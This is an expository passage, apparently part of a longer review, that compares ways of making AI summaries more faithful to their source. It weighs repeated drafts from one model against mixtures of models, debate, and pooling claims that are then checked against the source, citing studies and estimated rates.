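Running a second model always takes extra computation, which could instead be used to generate more summaries with the first. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, show how much a single model can achieve this way. The model writes 16 candidate summaries and 64 more for comparison. A program then picks the candidate that best combines agreement with those 64 and support from the source.

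On news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, this raised the average score of three older models from 39.4 to 52.4 on FIZZ, which measures how well the source supports a summary. Choosing by agreement alone gave 47.3, and choosing by a different source-checking score gave 55.8. Methods that check the source naturally do better on FIZZ, but the result suggests that comparing a summary with the source is a better way to choose than comparing it with other summaries.

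*Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) combines sentences from several drafts by one model. A program scores each sentence for relevance and support from the source, avoids repetition and arranges the selected sentences in the source's order. For Llama 3 8B on groups of news articles, the MiniCheck score rose from 60.5 to 83.2. Some of that rise may be due to the similarity between the automatic scores used to select and evaluate the sentences, but people also rated the summaries as more consistent with the source. The summaries were slightly less coherent, perhaps because their sentences came from different drafts.

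Both methods improved faithfulness scores without a second model. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that combining several answers from one strong model often beat combining answers from different models, though it tested this on general benchmarks. The advantage was greatest when the models differed in quality.

Studies of reasoning questions have tried to hold computation equal. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single models and groups the same budget of thinking tokens. *PACE* (2026) calculates from that paper's results that debate led by 7.7 points at 100 tokens, a budget so small that it cut the reasoning short. From 1,000 tokens upwards, single models led by 2.3 to 3.5 points. The computation wasn't exactly equal, because models don't use all the tokens they are allowed. Summarising is also a different task, but these results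 suggest that a group's success may come from extra computation rather than discussion.

Using several copies of a model doesn't reliably reduce errors. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) compared single copies of four models with three kinds of group, each made up of copies of one model. In one kind, a moderator kept only conclusions that at least two of three agents supported. The researchers counted unsupported or contradictory claims in the reasons given for each answer. The groups did clearly better than a single copy in four of 36 comparisons, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and clearly worse in eight, spread across the other three models. The other 24 showed no clear difference.

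Jang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini write the final answer from drafts by a very small Llama model. On medical exam questions, the share of claims that the reference material contradicted fell from 14.8% to 4.4%. The share was 4.2% for GPT-5.4-mini alone, so the Llama drafts gave no measurable benefit.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) is more favourable to mixing models. In its tests, models wrote explanations of another program's predictions, and using several models made the explanations more faithful in most of 25 experiments. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model, gained the most, while systems based on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did worse because the other models in the mix were weaker. Mixing models can therefore be a sensible precaution for someone who doesn't know which is best. No published study appears to have compared combined summaries from current leading models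 with repeated attempts by the best of them at equal cost.

### Pooling claims, then checking the source

An alternative to voting is to pool all the models' claims and keep those that the source supports, since the source is better evidence than agreement between models. Sung and colleagues' entailment model gives a rough idea of how well this would work. At its stricter setting, it accepted 85% of supported statements and 39% of unsupported ones.

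If that checker filtered the union of three independent summaries, the result would include the night bus qualifier 67% of the time (0.78 × 0.85) and the false claim 5.6% of the time (0.14 × 0.39), compared with 40% and 5% for a single unchecked summary. Pooling and checking would therefore keep many more true details for about the same risk of error. If the summarisers' decisions were partly shared, the figures would be 50% and 3.8%. These estimates assume that the checker is no more likely to accept summarisers' errors than other errors, which may be optimistic if it is a similar model. The pooled summary would also be longer, and someone would still have to decide what to cut.

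Pooling summaries can't restore a fact that every model drops. To find such omissions, a checker has to start from the source text, as *OmitEHR* does with hospital records. Where omissions are the main risk, this check may be more useful than adding a third model.
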